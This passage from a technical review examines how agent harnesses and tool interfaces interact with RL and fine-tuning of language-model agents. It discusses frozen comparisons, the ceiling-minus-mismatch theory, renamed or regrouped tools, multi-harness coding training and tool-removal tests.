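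The mathematics results also show why a harness can look useless before training. The untrained model hit the length limit in 96% of its answers and never gave a final answer in the required form. A long search for a better harness raised the share of answers in that form to only 0.63%. After a little training, a search one-tenth as long raised it from 0.83% to 4.38% (from 4 to 21 of 480 answers). These counts are small, but alternating between training and harness search ended more than 9 points above training alone.

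Alternating also beat training first and then redesigning the harness. *WHALE* attributes this to the model adapting too closely to a harness that later changes. It did not test the more usual order of finishing the interface and then training. The advantage depended on the length of each phase, since one alternating schedule reached only 16.7% in mathematics and another reached 28.3%. Every method's score is its best result on the test set, which has only 60 problems in mathematics, so the scores are probably somewhat too high.

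Even these controls don't show how much of the joint gain comes from the weights and how much from the harness. The weights in the last row were trained while the harness was changing, and they differ from the weights in the second row. Separating the two contributions would require testing the final weights with the starting harness and the starting weights with the final harness. The paper's tables include neither score, although getting both would take only more test runs.

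*Co-Harness* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) separates the effects of the harness and training less clearly, because each round changes both. Its system uses a language model to diagnose failed runs and repair the harness, then fine-tunes the agent on good runs from the repaired version. Averaged over two Qwen3 models and three mathematics competitions, the untrained models scored 54.2% with a human-designed harness and 58.5% with an automatically improved one. After one round of further repairs and fine-tuning they scored 73.5%, and after two rounds 78.9%.

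The first 4.3 points are an interface effect, although some of them may come from extra computation. In a case study with the smaller model, the system reached 63.3% on one competition by taking a majority vote over six attempts, and the same figure appears in the main results. The remaining 20.4 points combine the effects of harness repairs and fine-tuning. The paper doesn't include a run that fine-tunes the model under a fixed harness, which would be needed to separate the two.

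Chen and colleagues also argue that their method reduces "harness debt", a trained model's reliance on the harness used during its training. Their evidence is that scores rise in each round. But they measured those scores with the harness in place, so a model that relied heavily on it could have produced the same results.

The training method may affect whether the benefit of a good harness moves into the model's weights or stays in the harness. According to *Knowledge in the Harness, Reliability in the Weights* (2026), earlier work found that fine-tuning a model on its best runs under an improved harness moved the gain into the weights. In the paper's own RL experiments, the harness's rules stayed in the model's input throughout training, and the knowledge stayed in the harness. Training does little to make a model memorise a rule that it can read at every step.

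## Can an interface be judged with a model trained on another one?

Most teams judge a redesigned interface with a frozen comparison, in which they test the checkpoint they already have under both interfaces without retraining it for either. This needs only test runs, and automatic design systems such as Agent S4 choose among their candidates in the same way. However, a model trained with the old interface may do badly with a better one because it hasn't learned to use it.

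The result of comparing two interfaces can depend heavily on which checkpoint is tested. *GUI-360°* (2025) reports how often models choose the correct next step in Word, Excel and PowerPoint. Under interface A, the model sees a screenshot and gives the coordinates of its click. Interface B adds a list of the buttons and other controls on the screen, and the model names the one it wants. Adding the list raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 2.8% to 39.2%. It lowered a small Qwen model's accuracy by only 3.3 points before the model was fine-tuned on the benchmark's training data, but from 50.1% to 25.8% afterwards.

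*Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness* (Mu, Shen and Shu, 2026) gives a theory of such reversals. The theory splits an agent's result into the best result possible under the interface and the model's shortfall from that best.

### Ceiling and mismatch

An agent's policy is the probability it gives each possible action in each situation. The same weights can produce different policies under different interfaces because the model receives different text.

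Mu and colleagues score a policy by its regularised return, which is its reward minus a penalty for acting differently from a reference policy. In their training experiments, the reference is the untrained model under the same interface. Developers often include such a penalty in RL to stop a model drifting too far from its starting point. For a single decision, the regularised return is

J = Σ p(a) · [r(a) − τ · ln(p(a)/q(a))],

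where p(a) is the probability that the policy chooses action a, q(a) is the reference policy's probability for it, r(a) is the reward, and τ sets the size of the penalty.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(p‖q), measures how much one policy's action probabilities p differ from another policy's probabilities q. It is the average of ln(p(a)/q(a)) over actions a chosen by the first policy. It is zero when p and q are identical and large when the first policy often chooses actions that the second almost never chooses.

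The policy with the highest return is p\*(a) = q(a) · e^(r(a)/τ) / Z, where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. In other words, the best policy starts from the reference policy's habits and shifts them towards the actions that pay. Solving this equation for r(a) and substituting the result into the formula for J gives

J = τ · ln Z − τ · KL(p‖p\*) = C − M.

The first term, the ceiling C, is the highest return any policy can reach under the interface. The second term, the mismatch M, is the return a checkpoint loses by acting differently from the best policy. Because C doesn't contain p, training under a fixed interface changes only M. A new interface can change both terms.

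*RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm* (2025) proves this one-decision version for language models. Agents make many decisions, and *On the connection between Bregman divergence and value* (O'Donoghue, 2022) proves the corresponding result for long runs. Each decision adds its own KL term, and situations the policy reaches more often get more weight. *Provable Benefits of Regularization* (2026) has a version for runs with a fixed number of steps. Mu and colleagues added the application to interfaces.

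The equation is exact if there are finitely many situations and actions, the rewards are bounded, and the reference policy gives every available action a nonzero probability. But it applies to J, which can change differently from the success rate that a benchmark reports.

### When retraining rescues a redesign

For one checkpoint tested under both interfaces, the equation gives

J(B) − J(A) = (C_B − C_A) − (M_B − M_A).

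A frozen comparison measures the change in the ceiling minus the change in the mismatch. If the new interface raises the ceiling by less than it raises the mismatch, the checkpoint performs worse, and the team may reject an interface that would have been better after training. The same mechanism could explain why the ALFWorld models gained so little from a richer harness added after training. The interaction between interface and training consists only of changes in mismatch, because the ceilings cancel.

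Suppose the team retrains its checkpoint TA under B and gets TB. The new agent has a return of C_B − M(TB, B), and the old one has C_A − M(TA, A). The new agent is better exactly when

M(TB, B) < (C_B − C_A) + M(TA, A).

So retraining has to bring the mismatch below the gain in the ceiling plus whatever mismatch the old agent already had.

Mu and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that chooses once between two actions. Under A, the first action earns 1 and the second earns nothing. Under B, the first earns nothing and the second earns more than 1, here 2. The reference policy chooses each action half the time, and τ is 0.5.

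| Policy and interface | Chooses first action | Average reward | Ceiling C | Mismatch M | Return J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained under A, tested under A | 88% | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0 | 0.72 |
| Trained under A, tested under B | 88% | 0.24 | 1.66 | 1.59 | 0.07 |
| Fully retrained under B, tested under B | 2% | 1.96 | 1.66 | 0 | 1.66 |

B looks much worse in a frozen comparison, where the return falls from 0.72 to 0.07. But the new agent beats the old one once retraining reduces the mismatch from 1.59 to below about 0.95. This requires the agent to choose the first action less than about 63% of the time, so it can beat the old agent before it prefers the better action.

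### Changing only the presentation

To test the theory, Mu and colleagues used three kinds of small web-page task from the MiniWoB++ benchmark. The agent ticks checkboxes with given labels, ticks checkboxes whose labels are synonyms of given words, or clicks numbers in ascending order. It can make at most ten decisions, each of which shrinks the reward by 5%. The tasks are small enough for a computer to list every situation and calculate the best policy exactly. The model, Qwen3.5-2B, chose from a full menu of actions with one-letter codes, which let the researchers directly read the probability it gave each action.

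They trained one copy of the model under each of six interfaces and tested every copy under all six. Under each interface, the copy trained with it had preferences closest to those of the best policy. Training taught the copies to do the tasks, but part of what they learned was specific to their own interface.

In the next test, Mu and colleagues reversed the order of the fields in the record the agent reads at each step. The fields describe the task, the state of the page and the available actions, and their contents did not change. They also kept the reference policy fixed, so the best policy and the ceiling stayed the same. After the reversal, the trained model ranked a different action first in 52% of situations, and its success rate fell from 85.0% to 19.2%. Its mismatch rose from 0.015 to 0.484, and this increase accounts for the entire loss of return.

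Other changes had smaller effects. Reassigning the one-letter codes reduced success to between 57% and 68%, depending on the new assignment, and showing the menu as a list raised it slightly, to 86.0%. The results show that in a comparison with a frozen model, an interface can score 66 points lower even when it is no worse for an ideal agent. They cover only the trained checkpoint, so they don't show whether training created the sensitivity to field order.

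### Batched clicks

A second experiment changed the actions available to the agent. Under interface A, the agent makes one click per decision. Interface B adds actions that make two clicks in one decision, which saves time and raises the ceiling slightly, from 0.438 to 0.450. Mu and colleagues made two copies of a checkpoint trained under A, trained one further under each interface for the same number of updates, and tested both copies under A and B.

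| Checkpoint | Success with single clicks (A) | Success with batched clicks (B) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained under A | 85.0% | 72.9% |
| Trained further under A | 83.4% | 75.7% |
| Retrained under B | 78.3% | 88.2% |

The original checkpoint scored 12 points lower with the new interface, because the mismatch rose about ten times as much as the ceiling. After retraining, the new agent scored 3.1 points higher than the original and 4.8 points higher than the agent with extra training under A. Under the equation, the new agent's mismatch had to fall below 0.027, and it fell to 0.019.

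Almost a quarter of the interaction, measured in return, came from the retrained model getting worse with single clicks. During retraining, the checkpoint first came to do better with batched clicks than with single ones, and only later beat the original agent. A team that stopped between those points would have found that its checkpoint did better with batched clicks, but its agent would still have been worse than the original.

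### Nine rejected interfaces

The other four interfaces were an automatic check before risky actions, a tool for checking a proposed action, a similar tool with a language model as reviewer, and a set of extra instructions. Any of the six could replace any other, which makes 30 possible changes. A frozen comparison rejects 22 of them. In 13 of those cases, the new ceiling was no higher than the return the old agent already had, so no amount of retraining could help. Mu and colleagues retrained the models for the other nine:

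| Change of interface | Ceiling | Return before retraining | Return after retraining | Success after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batched clicks → extra instructions | +0.068 | −0.054 | +0.085 | +9.0 pp |
| Single clicks → extra instructions | +0.081 | −0.004 | +0.085 | +8.7 pp |
| Checking tool → batched clicks | +0.078 | −0.040 | +0.083 | +11.7 pp |
| Reviewer tool → batched clicks | +0.075 | −0.040 | +0.071 | +12.6 pp |
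| Automatic check → extra instructions | +0.038 | −0.018 | +0.045 | −0.5 pp |
| Batched clicks → automatic check | +0.030 | −0.055 | +0.042 | +9.8 pp |
| Single clicks → batched clicks | +0.012 | −0.110 | +0.008 | +3.1 pp |
| Reviewer tool → checking tool | −0.003 | −0.004 | −0.001 | +0.1 pp |
| Batched clicks → single clicks | −0.012 | −0.060 | −0.002 | −2.5 pp |

All seven changes that raised the ceiling ended with a higher return than the original agent, and the two that lowered it gained nothing. The frozen comparison was therefore right about 15 of its 22 rejections and wrong about seven. The size of the initial loss was a poor predictor of the later gain. Two changes each produced a loss of 0.004 with the frozen model, but one later tied for the largest gain and the other gained nothing. The fifth row shows that return and success can differ, since the return rose while the success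 rate fell by half a point.

The retrained agents had more training than the originals, but Mu and colleagues report a control with equal extra training for only two of the nine changes. The equation makes up for most of the missing controls, because further training under the old interface can add at most the mismatch that remains there, which was no more than 0.024 in any of the nine cases. Six of the seven gains are larger than that, and the seventh, from replacing single clicks with batched ones, had a control. However, each result comes from a single training run.

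The theory also predicted the gains well. To make each prediction, Mu and colleagues took the new ceiling and subtracted the mismatch of a model trained under the new interface from the start. For the eight changes they predicted in advance, the predicted and actual gains had a rank correlation of 0.95 (1 means the same order), compared with 0.17 for predictions from the frozen comparison. This is good evidence for the theory, but the method is not much use as a shortcut because a team that has already trained a model under the new interface can test it directly.

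### What the ceiling depends on

The interface with extra instructions offers the same actions, with the same effects, as the one with single clicks, so a perfect agent would complete the same tasks under both. But the ceiling is 0.081 higher with the extra instructions, because the reference policy is the untrained model, which acts differently when it reads them. The ceiling therefore depends on the model's behavior before training and on τ, as well as on the tools.

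Mu and colleagues give a formula that makes this dependence explicit for a single pass-or-fail task in which actions have predictable effects and speed doesn't matter:

C = τ · ln(1 + S · (e^(1/τ) − 1)),

where S is the reference policy's chance of completing the task. With τ at 0.1, the ceiling is 0.54 if S is 1%, and 0.93 if S is 50%. On such a task, the interface with the higher ceiling is simply the one under which the reference model succeeds more often. If the untrained model is the reference, testing it under the new interface, the cheapest run available, gives some information about the ceiling.

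However, this may not hold for an average over many tasks, because the formula isn't linear in S. Real projects also differ from the formula's assumptions. In *MLToolBench*, for example, the diagnostic tools barely helped the untrained model but helped the trained one a lot.

### Five coding harnesses

Nobody can calculate the best policy for realistic software tasks, so both terms have to be estimated. Mu and colleagues ran one frozen model, Qwen3.5-9B, in five harnesses on Terminal-Bench Lite, a benchmark of command-line tasks. The model's success rate ranged from 47.9% to 64.1%.

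They then estimated the ceiling and the mismatch on three of the tasks, using the stronger GPT-5.6 Luna in place of the unknown best policy. At each recorded decision, they sampled 128 possible next actions from Qwen and 64 from GPT-5.6 Luna, without carrying them out. They sorted the actions into 13 categories, such as inspecting files, modifying them and planning. They used GPT-5.6 Luna's regularised return to estimate the ceiling, and the difference between the two models' choices to estimate the mismatch.

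| Harness | Estimated C | Estimated M | Estimated C − M | Success rate | Decisions per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminus-2 | 0.431 | 0.134 | 0.297 | 64.1% | 4.9 |
| mini-SWE-agent | 0.631 | 0.335 | 0.296 | 59.8% | 8.6 |
| DeepSeek Harness | 0.590 | 0.382 | 0.208 | 54.7% | 8.6 |
| Pi coding-agent | 0.383 | 0.206 | 0.177 | 51.3% | 6.6 |
| DeepAgents | 0.261 | 0.429 | −0.168 | 47.9% | 14.2 |

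The estimated difference ranks the five harnesses in the same order as their success rates, which neither term does alone. The table also suggests that DeepAgents did badly because its losses accumulate over more decisions. Its mismatch per decision is close to that of Terminus-2, but the model makes nearly three times as many decisions in each run.

A random ordering of five harnesses would match the success rates only once in 120 tries, but the match is more fragile than that makes it sound. The top two estimates differ by 0.001. The success rates come from three runs on 39 tasks, so neighbouring harnesses are only four to six successes apart out of 117. (Mu and colleagues give 39 as the size of the benchmark, but *Mid-Harness* (2026) and the registry page of its developer, OpenThoughts, give 100.)

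The estimates are also poor as absolute values. Here Qwen serves as its own reference policy, so there is no penalty, and the true C − M must equal its success rate. A success rate can't be negative, but the estimate for DeepAgents is −0.168. This is less surprising because the stronger model may fall short of the real ceiling, the mismatch formula is designed to give an upper limit, and the categories treat very different commands as the same action.

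The equation is therefore proved, and the MiniWoB++ experiments measure both of its terms exactly. For coding agents, the only evidence is that rough estimates came out in the correct order in one test. According to the estimates, mini-SWE-agent and DeepSeek Harness have the highest ceilings and a large mismatch, as batched clicks did before retraining, so they might overtake Terminus-2 with a model trained to use them. Mu and colleagues did no retraining in the coding test, so they did not check this.

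### Retraining on real repositories

A team can also skip the estimates and train a model under each interface. Tang, Tao and colleagues (2026) did this with Qwen3.5-9B on software repair in *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model*. They started with the mini-SWE-agent harness. During RL, a stronger model repeatedly read the agent's runs and added tools (such as one that restores a single file), automatic reminders and test reports. They then trained a new copy of the model with the finished harness from the start. For comparison, they ran an equally long harness search without training the model, then trained another copy with the resulting harness.

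| Benchmark | Trained and tested with original harness | Same checkpoint, tested with finished harness | Trained and tested with finished harness | Trained and tested with harness from frozen search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 52.2% | 54.2% | 56.8% | 55.2% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 28.0% | 33.3% | 38.3% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 34.6% | 36.9% | 38.9% | 37.0% |

In this case the frozen comparison correctly favoured the new harness but showed only about half the gain. Adding the finished harness to the checkpoint trained without it raised scores by 2.0, 5.3 and 2.3 points, while training with it from the start gave scores 4.6, 10.3 and 4.3 points above the original agent's. Judging candidates with an untrained model also led to a weaker harness, which scored 1.6 to 5.3 points lower after training (last column). Tang and colleagues trained each version only once, so the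 smaller differences could be due to chance.

A frozen comparison can work much better when the redesign takes over part of the model's job. In the search-question experiments in *WHALE*, Kim and colleagues did as well by changing only the harness as by training alone, with only 6% as many runs of the agent. The improved harness rewrote the model's search queries and controlled how many documents came back. The share of runs that retrieved a document containing the answer rose from 27% to 61%, without any change to the weights.

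## Does a training gain survive when the interface is changed or removed?

A frozen comparison, which runs one checkpoint with two interfaces, can help evaluate the checkpoint as well as the interfaces. If a trained model performs well with the tools used in training but badly with slightly different ones, part of its training gain depends on those particular tools.

In the cleanest version of this test, the tasks, the available actions and their effects all stay the same, and only names or formats change. An agent that has learned to shop online should still manage when the `click` action becomes `press`. Let B′ be a rewritten copy of the training interface B. The surviving gain is the training effect under B′:

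S(TB, B′) − S(U, B′).

Evaluators need the untrained model's score because rewriting the interface can make the tasks harder or easier for every model. If the new names lower the trained model's score from 60% to 45% and the untrained model's from 30% to 15%, the trained model still leads by 30 points, so the whole training gain has survived.

### New names for the same actions

*What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* applies this test, under the name PIPE, to 16 environments from the AgentBench and AgentGym collections. The team wrote two sets of new action names for each environment, one of synonyms and one of meaningless symbols. The descriptions of what each action does stayed in the prompt, so an agent that followed them had all the information it needed.

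The AgentLM models, which are Llama 2 models fine-tuned on recorded AgentBench runs, had the largest losses, all in WebShop. AgentLM-14B fell from 61.2 to 4.4 with synonyms and to 3.1 with symbols, and the smaller and larger versions fell about as far. GPT-3.5, by comparison, rose from 46.0 to 56.4 with synonyms and to 50.5 with symbols. Records of failed runs suggest that fine-tuned agents keep using the action names they were trained on. In AgentGym's version of WebShop, one such agent kept writing `click` after the environment had told it that only `find` and `press` were valid.

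The effect was much smaller in other cases. In a database environment, AgentLM-14B lost nothing, although the 70-billion-parameter version fell from 42.0 to 2.0 with synonyms. The symbol names are also a less reliable test than the synonyms, because they may cause trouble unrelated to fine-tuning on agent runs. GPT-5 Mini fell from 36.2 to 1.3 in WebShop with symbols but lost only 2 points with synonyms. The AgentBench results also can't show how much of AgentLM's training gain survived, because they don't include the original Llama 2 models.

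The AgentGym results can, because the team fine-tuned four newer models and tested each before and after. The training effects, in points, were:

| Model | Names in the test | WebShop | ScienceWorld | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-4B | original | +57.4 | +33.9 | +23.0 |
| | synonyms | +39.0 | +11.1 | +3.5 |
| | symbols | +58.9 | +9.5 | −0.5 |
| Gemma3-12B | original | +70.5 | +46.0 | +23.5 |
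| | synonyms | +62.4 | +21.4 | +6.5 |
| | symbols | +65.9 | +20.8 | −14.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | original | +75.7 | +26.1 | +5.0 |
| | synonyms | +67.1 | +11.8 | −10.5 |
| | symbols | +70.1 | +8.7 | −14.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | original | +79.3 | +26.6 | +4.5 |
| | synonyms | +74.6 | +14.3 | −5.0 |
| | symbols | +72.1 | +4.2 | −9.0 |

In WebShop, at least two-thirds of the gain survived in every case, whereas AgentLM collapsed there. In ScienceWorld, roughly a sixth to a half survived. In ALFWorld, both Qwen models improved slightly with the original names, but once the names changed, they fell below their untrained versions by a larger margin. Some environments had no gain to test. For example, fine-tuning lowered Qwen3-8B's score on mazes from 80 to 16 even with the original names.

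Interface Reliance measures how strongly an agent prefers the original action names when each action also has a synonym that works equally well. If an agent uses original names n₁ times and synonyms n₂ times in a task, the ratio for that task is (n₁ + 1)/(n₂ + 1). Interface Reliance is the geometric mean of this ratio over all tasks, so a value of 1 means no preference. In AgentBench's ALFWorld, the middle-sized AgentLM scored 15.5 and GPT-3.5 scored 0.96.

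In WebShop, however, AgentLM's Interface Reliance was 1.00, even though renaming had almost eliminated its score there. The measure averages counts over two runs, one listing the original names first and one listing the synonyms first, so an agent that always picked the first name would also score 1. The measure can confirm that an agent habitually uses the old names, but testing whether it depends on them still requires removing them.

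The amount of fine-tuning matters too. The team trained Qwen3-8B on the AgentLM data for eight passes and tested it after each. In the database environment, early training raised the score with the original names and lowered it with new ones. Later passes recovered much of the loss with new names. Someone who chooses a checkpoint by the original score alone could pick one that depends heavily on the names.

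### Regrouped tools

All of these models learned by imitation. Kim and colleagues ran a similar test on the models they had trained with RL in ALFWorld. Their milder rewrite renames the 13 tools and their arguments, and their stronger one also merges the tools into five. Each model kept the harness it had trained with, which supplied either little information (low) or a lot (high). These are the training effects in points:

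| Model and algorithm | Harness | Original tools | Renamed | Regrouped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, GRPO | low | +54.7 | +12.5 | −0.2 |
| 3B, GRPO | high | +55.8 | +48.8 | +46.3 |
| 3B, GiGPO | low | +64.3 | +56.2 | +25.4 |
| 3B, GiGPO | high | +68.2 | +63.2 | +56.4 |
| 7B, GRPO | low | +48.2 | +46.4 | −10.8 |
| 7B, GRPO | high | +48.9 | +48.5 | +17.2 |
| 7B, GiGPO | low | +73.6 | +67.0 | +19.7 |
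| 7B, GiGPO | high | +57.9 | +56.2 | +33.8 |

Renaming did little damage except in the first row. Regrouping the tools did much more, and the amount of damage depended on the harness. The two 7B models trained with GRPO had gained almost the same number of points with the original tools. With regrouped tools, one kept about a third of its gain, while the other completed 2.7% of tasks, compared with 13.5% for the untrained model.

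Models trained under the high harness kept more of their gain than those trained under the low one in all four pairs. Results for the middle harness, which the table leaves out, are mixed. With GRPO, the 7B model trained under it kept 37.0 of 60.1 points, more than the one trained under the high harness, but with GiGPO it kept 11.2 of 66.9, less than the one trained under the low harness. Each figure probably comes from a single training run, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

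Kim and colleagues also sorted the tool calls of the 7B models trained with GiGPO. After the tools were regrouped, 81.2% of the low-harness model's calls had an invalid format. It wrote calls such as `GoTo("countertop 1")` and `GoToDiningTable("diningtable 1")`, which belong to neither the old tools nor the new ones, so it was not simply repeating old names, as in WebShop. The high-harness model wrote 95.7% of its calls in a valid format, but its task completion rate was still 17.3 points lower than with the original tools, mainly because about a third of its valid-format calls were impossible in the current situation.

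In WebShop, they made the opposite change, splitting the general `Click` tool into five, including one for choosing a product option. The 3B model trained with GiGPO under the low harness fell from 54.7% to 33.5%. The one trained under the high harness, which lists the options selected so far, fell only from 65.3% to 61.9%. This test has no scores for untrained models. But splitting tools hardly affected the untrained models in Liu and colleagues' schema experiments, which makes it more likely that the low-harness model's 21-point loss was related to its training.

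### One schema or several

If training with one set of tools makes a model depend on it, training with several might reduce that dependence. Liu and colleagues tested this in their simulated environment. They trained Qwen3-4B on 2,000 requests by SFT or by RL with GRPO, using either the original schema alone or a rotation of seven schemas. For six of the twelve test schemas, the table gives the untrained model's success rate and the change in points after training, averaged over three training runs.

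| Schema in the test | Untrained | SFT, original only | SFT, seven schemas | RL, original only | RL, seven schemas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 77% | +2 | −8 | +5 | +4 |
| All tools in a domain merged | 36% | +11 | +34 | +11 | +43 |
| Tools merged by class | 66% | −26 | 0 | +5 | +5 |
| Arguments sent one at a time | 28% | −10 | +23 | +2 | +34 |
| One value looked up first | 77% | −13 | −4 | +6 | +11 |
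| Available methods looked up first | 7% | −5 | +67 | +6 | +68 |

All or most of the gain from RL usually survived a change of schema. RL on the original schema added 5 points with that schema and at least 4 with every other schema except the one that takes arguments one at a time, where it added only 2. SFT on the original schema added 2 points with that schema but lowered scores by as much as 26 points with others. This may be because SFT teaches the model to copy particular calls from someone else's runs, while RL strengthens choices the model already makes.

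But RL doesn't guarantee that a gain will survive, as the ALFWorld models trained with GRPO show. The difference may depend on how much training had to change the model. Qwen3-4B already handled 77% of the requests before training and gained 5 points. The ALFWorld models started at 29% or lower and gained about 50 points or more, and much more of that gain could come from habits tied to the tools.

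Training on the original schema alone did not fix the hard schemas, whichever method was used. Training on seven schemas did, and RL avoided the 8-point loss that SFT caused on the original schema. Liu and colleagues found that this fix required the schema to be in the training data, the environment to reject invalid calls, and RL to run without the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model.

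Even after varied training, the model's performance still depended on its interface. In a further SFT experiment, the gains extended to new combinations of the interface changes used in training and to close variants, but not to new kinds of change. When Liu and colleagues rewrote the tools of four existing benchmarks, RL on the mixture raised scores by an average of 3 points with schema types included in the training and 0.3 points with other types. The model had learned several interfaces instead of one, which is useful to a developer who knows which interfaces the model will use.

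### A whole new harness

Moving a coding agent to a different harness changes its tools, its instructions and the form of its results at once. In *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents*, Le, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether training in four harnesses carries over to a fifth. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on successful runs from Aider, OpenHands, Qwen Code and SWE-agent. They then trained two RL versions from that SFT checkpoint on the same 5,543 recorded attempts at 183 coding tasks.

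GRPO compares each attempt's reward with its group's average, and the two versions differed only in how they formed the groups. Within grouped attempts at the same task in the same harness, while Cross grouped attempts at the same task from all four harnesses. If every attempt at a task succeeds in OpenHands and every attempt fails in Aider, Within learns nothing from those attempts because none differs from its group's average. Cross reinforces the OpenHands attempts and discourages the Aider ones. Cross therefore has more to learn from, but some of what it learns may be specific to OpenHands. Under Within, 55.1% of attempts had zero credit, compared with none under Cross.

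These are the success rates on SWE-bench Verified in the four training harnesses:

| Checkpoint | Aider | SWE-agent | Qwen Code | OpenHands | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 2.0% | 4.9% | 7.4% | 8.5% | 5.70% |
| RL, Within | 1.7% | 5.9% | 6.9% | 10.2% | 6.18% |
| RL, Cross | 2.7% | 5.4% | 7.4% | 10.3% | 6.46% |

RL added an average of 0.48 points with Within and 0.77 with Cross. Even the larger gain is uncertain, because its 99% confidence interval, corrected for the number of comparisons, runs from −0.21 to +1.75 points. The harness made a much bigger difference. Averaged over all six model versions in the study, success ranged from 2.14% in Aider to 9.27% in OpenHands, a gap of 7.13 points.

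The fifth harness was a minimal one that none of the models had trained in. The estimated gains over SFT on this harness were −0.03 points for Within and +0.13 for Cross, with eight attempts per task. These results don't establish that the gains failed to transfer, because the test could reliably detect only differences of about 0.9 to 1.1 points, by the study's own calculation. It would probably have missed the 0.77-point gain even if all of it had carried over.

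The models' behaviour also depended more on the harness than on the training. Le and colleagues sorted each step into categories such as searching, editing and testing, and found that the mix of actions hardly differed between the SFT and Cross models in the same harness. The smallest difference between two harnesses was at least 59 times the largest difference between those two models.

These results don't show that training generally matters less than the harness. Both RL versions learned from a fixed set of old attempts, so they couldn't learn from new attempts of their own. One extra run collected fresh attempts halfway through and gained an inconclusive 0.13 points over Cross. The model was also weak. Its average success rate was below 10% in every harness, and it failed in all four harnesses on most of the 1,008 tasks originally collected for training. Even the SFT stage had added only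 0.15 points to the pretrained model's average. The small gains therefore reflect one mild training recipe on tasks that were mostly too hard. The 7.13 points are also the gap between the best and worst of four very different harnesses, a much larger change than most redesigns of a single interface.

Other systems have reported much larger training effects. Le and colleagues summarise three of them:

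- Polar trained Qwen3.5-4B separately in four coding harnesses and tested each model in its own. The gains on SWE-bench Verified ranged from 0.6 points in Qwen Code to 22.6 in Codex.
- OpenForgeRL trained an assistant in one harness, and it gained 3.3 and 4.6 points in two harnesses it had never seen. When training included those two harnesses as well, the gains there rose to 9.5 and 20.3 points.
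- Orchard fine-tuned one model on runs from mini-SWE-agent and another on runs from OpenHands. Each solved between 53.5% and 57.9% of SWE-bench Verified in its own harness, but only 19.0% to 28.0% in the other's.

Orchard's result is the clearest sign that a large part of a coding agent's ability can depend on its harness. But we can't determine how much of the training gain remained after the harness was changed, because the summary gives no scores for the untrained model.

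### Taking the tool away

A more drastic test removes a tool altogether. Researchers have done this most carefully with models that answer questions about images and can crop and enlarge part of a picture. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, trained two such models by RL with the cropping tool available. They tested each at 21 points during training, both with and without the tool. Their method, called MED, splits the training gain as follows:

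gain with the tool = gain without the tool + change in what the tool adds.

The tool's contribution is the score with it minus the score without it. In an invented example, training raises a model's score from 40% to 60% with the tool and from 45% to 58% without it. The tool lowers the score by 5 points before training and raises it by 2 points after. The 20-point gain with the tool therefore consists of 13 points that remain without it and 7 that come from the change in its contribution. In the four-score table, if interface A is the one without the tool, the 13 points are the training effect under A and the 7 points are the interaction.

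Most of the improvement remained without the tool. To reduce this to one number, Ma and colleagues plotted each part over the whole of training and compared the areas under the curves. The tool's share was 0.30 for Qwen2.5-VL, which had not previously been trained with the cropping tool, and 0.22 for Qwen3-VL, which had. These are shares of all the movement during training, not of the final gain. The areas also ignore sign, and because Qwen3-VL improved more without the tool than with it, its 0.22 measures a decline in the tool's advantage.

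When tested without the tool, the two models reached 63.6% and 68.1% after training with it, and 64.4% and 67.8% after training without it using the same procedure. Training with the tool rather than without it made almost no difference to how well the models performed without it.

Training mostly reduced the harm the tool did. A tool can lower a model's accuracy even when the model never calls it, because the tool's description in the prompt can distract the model. When Ma and colleagues showed the description but blocked the tool, accuracy was 5.8 points lower for Qwen2.5-VL and 13.0 points lower for Qwen3-VL than in tests that never mentioned the tool. During training, both models got fewer questions wrong that they would have got right without the tool, but they did not become much better at using it to answer questions they would otherwise have got wrong. In a sample of 100 questions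 that Qwen2.5-VL still failed without calling the tool, Ma and colleagues judged that it should have called the tool in 82. In 99 other failures, it called the tool, but in 52 of them it chose the wrong area.

Guo, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *With Tools or Because of Tools?*, examined two finished agents, Thyme and DeepEyesV2, which write code to manipulate images and do calculations. They told each agent to answer without code, and they trained a comparison model on data from the same pool as DeepEyesV2's, with every tool call removed. Of the problems DeepEyesV2 solved with tools, 93.2% were also solved by DeepEyesV2 without tools or by the comparison model. The figure for Thyme was 96.0%.

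Those percentages are somewhat high because either of two alternatives could supply the right answer. Comparing each agent with and without tools is more informative. On problems where DeepEyesV2 used a tool, having tools corrected 9.3% of all answers and turned 9.4% from right to wrong. For Thyme, the figures were 4.5% and 4.0%. The agents were trained to write code, so the unfamiliar instruction not to write it would tend to lower their scores without tools. The result is stronger because they did so well despite this.

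Some of the gain does depend on tools, though the averages obscure this. On MathVista, a mathematics benchmark, DeepEyesV2 scored 4.2 points above Qwen2.5-VL with tools and 5.5 above it without them. On TreeBench, a benchmark of real-world images, DeepEyesV2 scored 4.5 points above Qwen2.5-VL with tools but 3.9 below it without them.

### From images to software

These findings apply only in part to software agents. A model that loses its cropping tool can still answer from the picture, but an agent that loses all its tools can't edit a workbook or run a project's tests, so it scores zero before and after training, regardless of what it learned. The useful test for software agents removes only the tools that the redesign added.

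Two of the projects described earlier allow this calculation. On the machine-learning tasks of *MLToolBench*, training added 33.6 points with the diagnostic tools and 16.8 without them, where the trained model scored 51.2%. For the desktop agent in *ToolCUA*, training added 18.7 points when it had tools as well as the screen, and 13.9 with the screen alone. At least half of the gain remained without the tools in both cases, but the tools mattered more to the gain than they did for the cropping models.

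In both cases the original interface still offered a way to do the job. The machine-learning agent could write its own checks, and the desktop agent could click through menus. If a new tool supplies facts that the agent can't get any other way, removing the tool would lower the score however well the agent had been trained. That loss would measure the value of the information and would not be evidence that training had taught the agent only to operate the tool.

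### If the interface never changes

A reasonable objection to all of these tests is that interface-specific skill is real skill, and that a test with new names measures something customers don't need. For example, a company that sells a spreadsheet agent controls both the model and the tools. Its customers will never rename `delete_columns`, and they get a correctly edited workbook whether the model understands column deletion in general or has only learned this one call.

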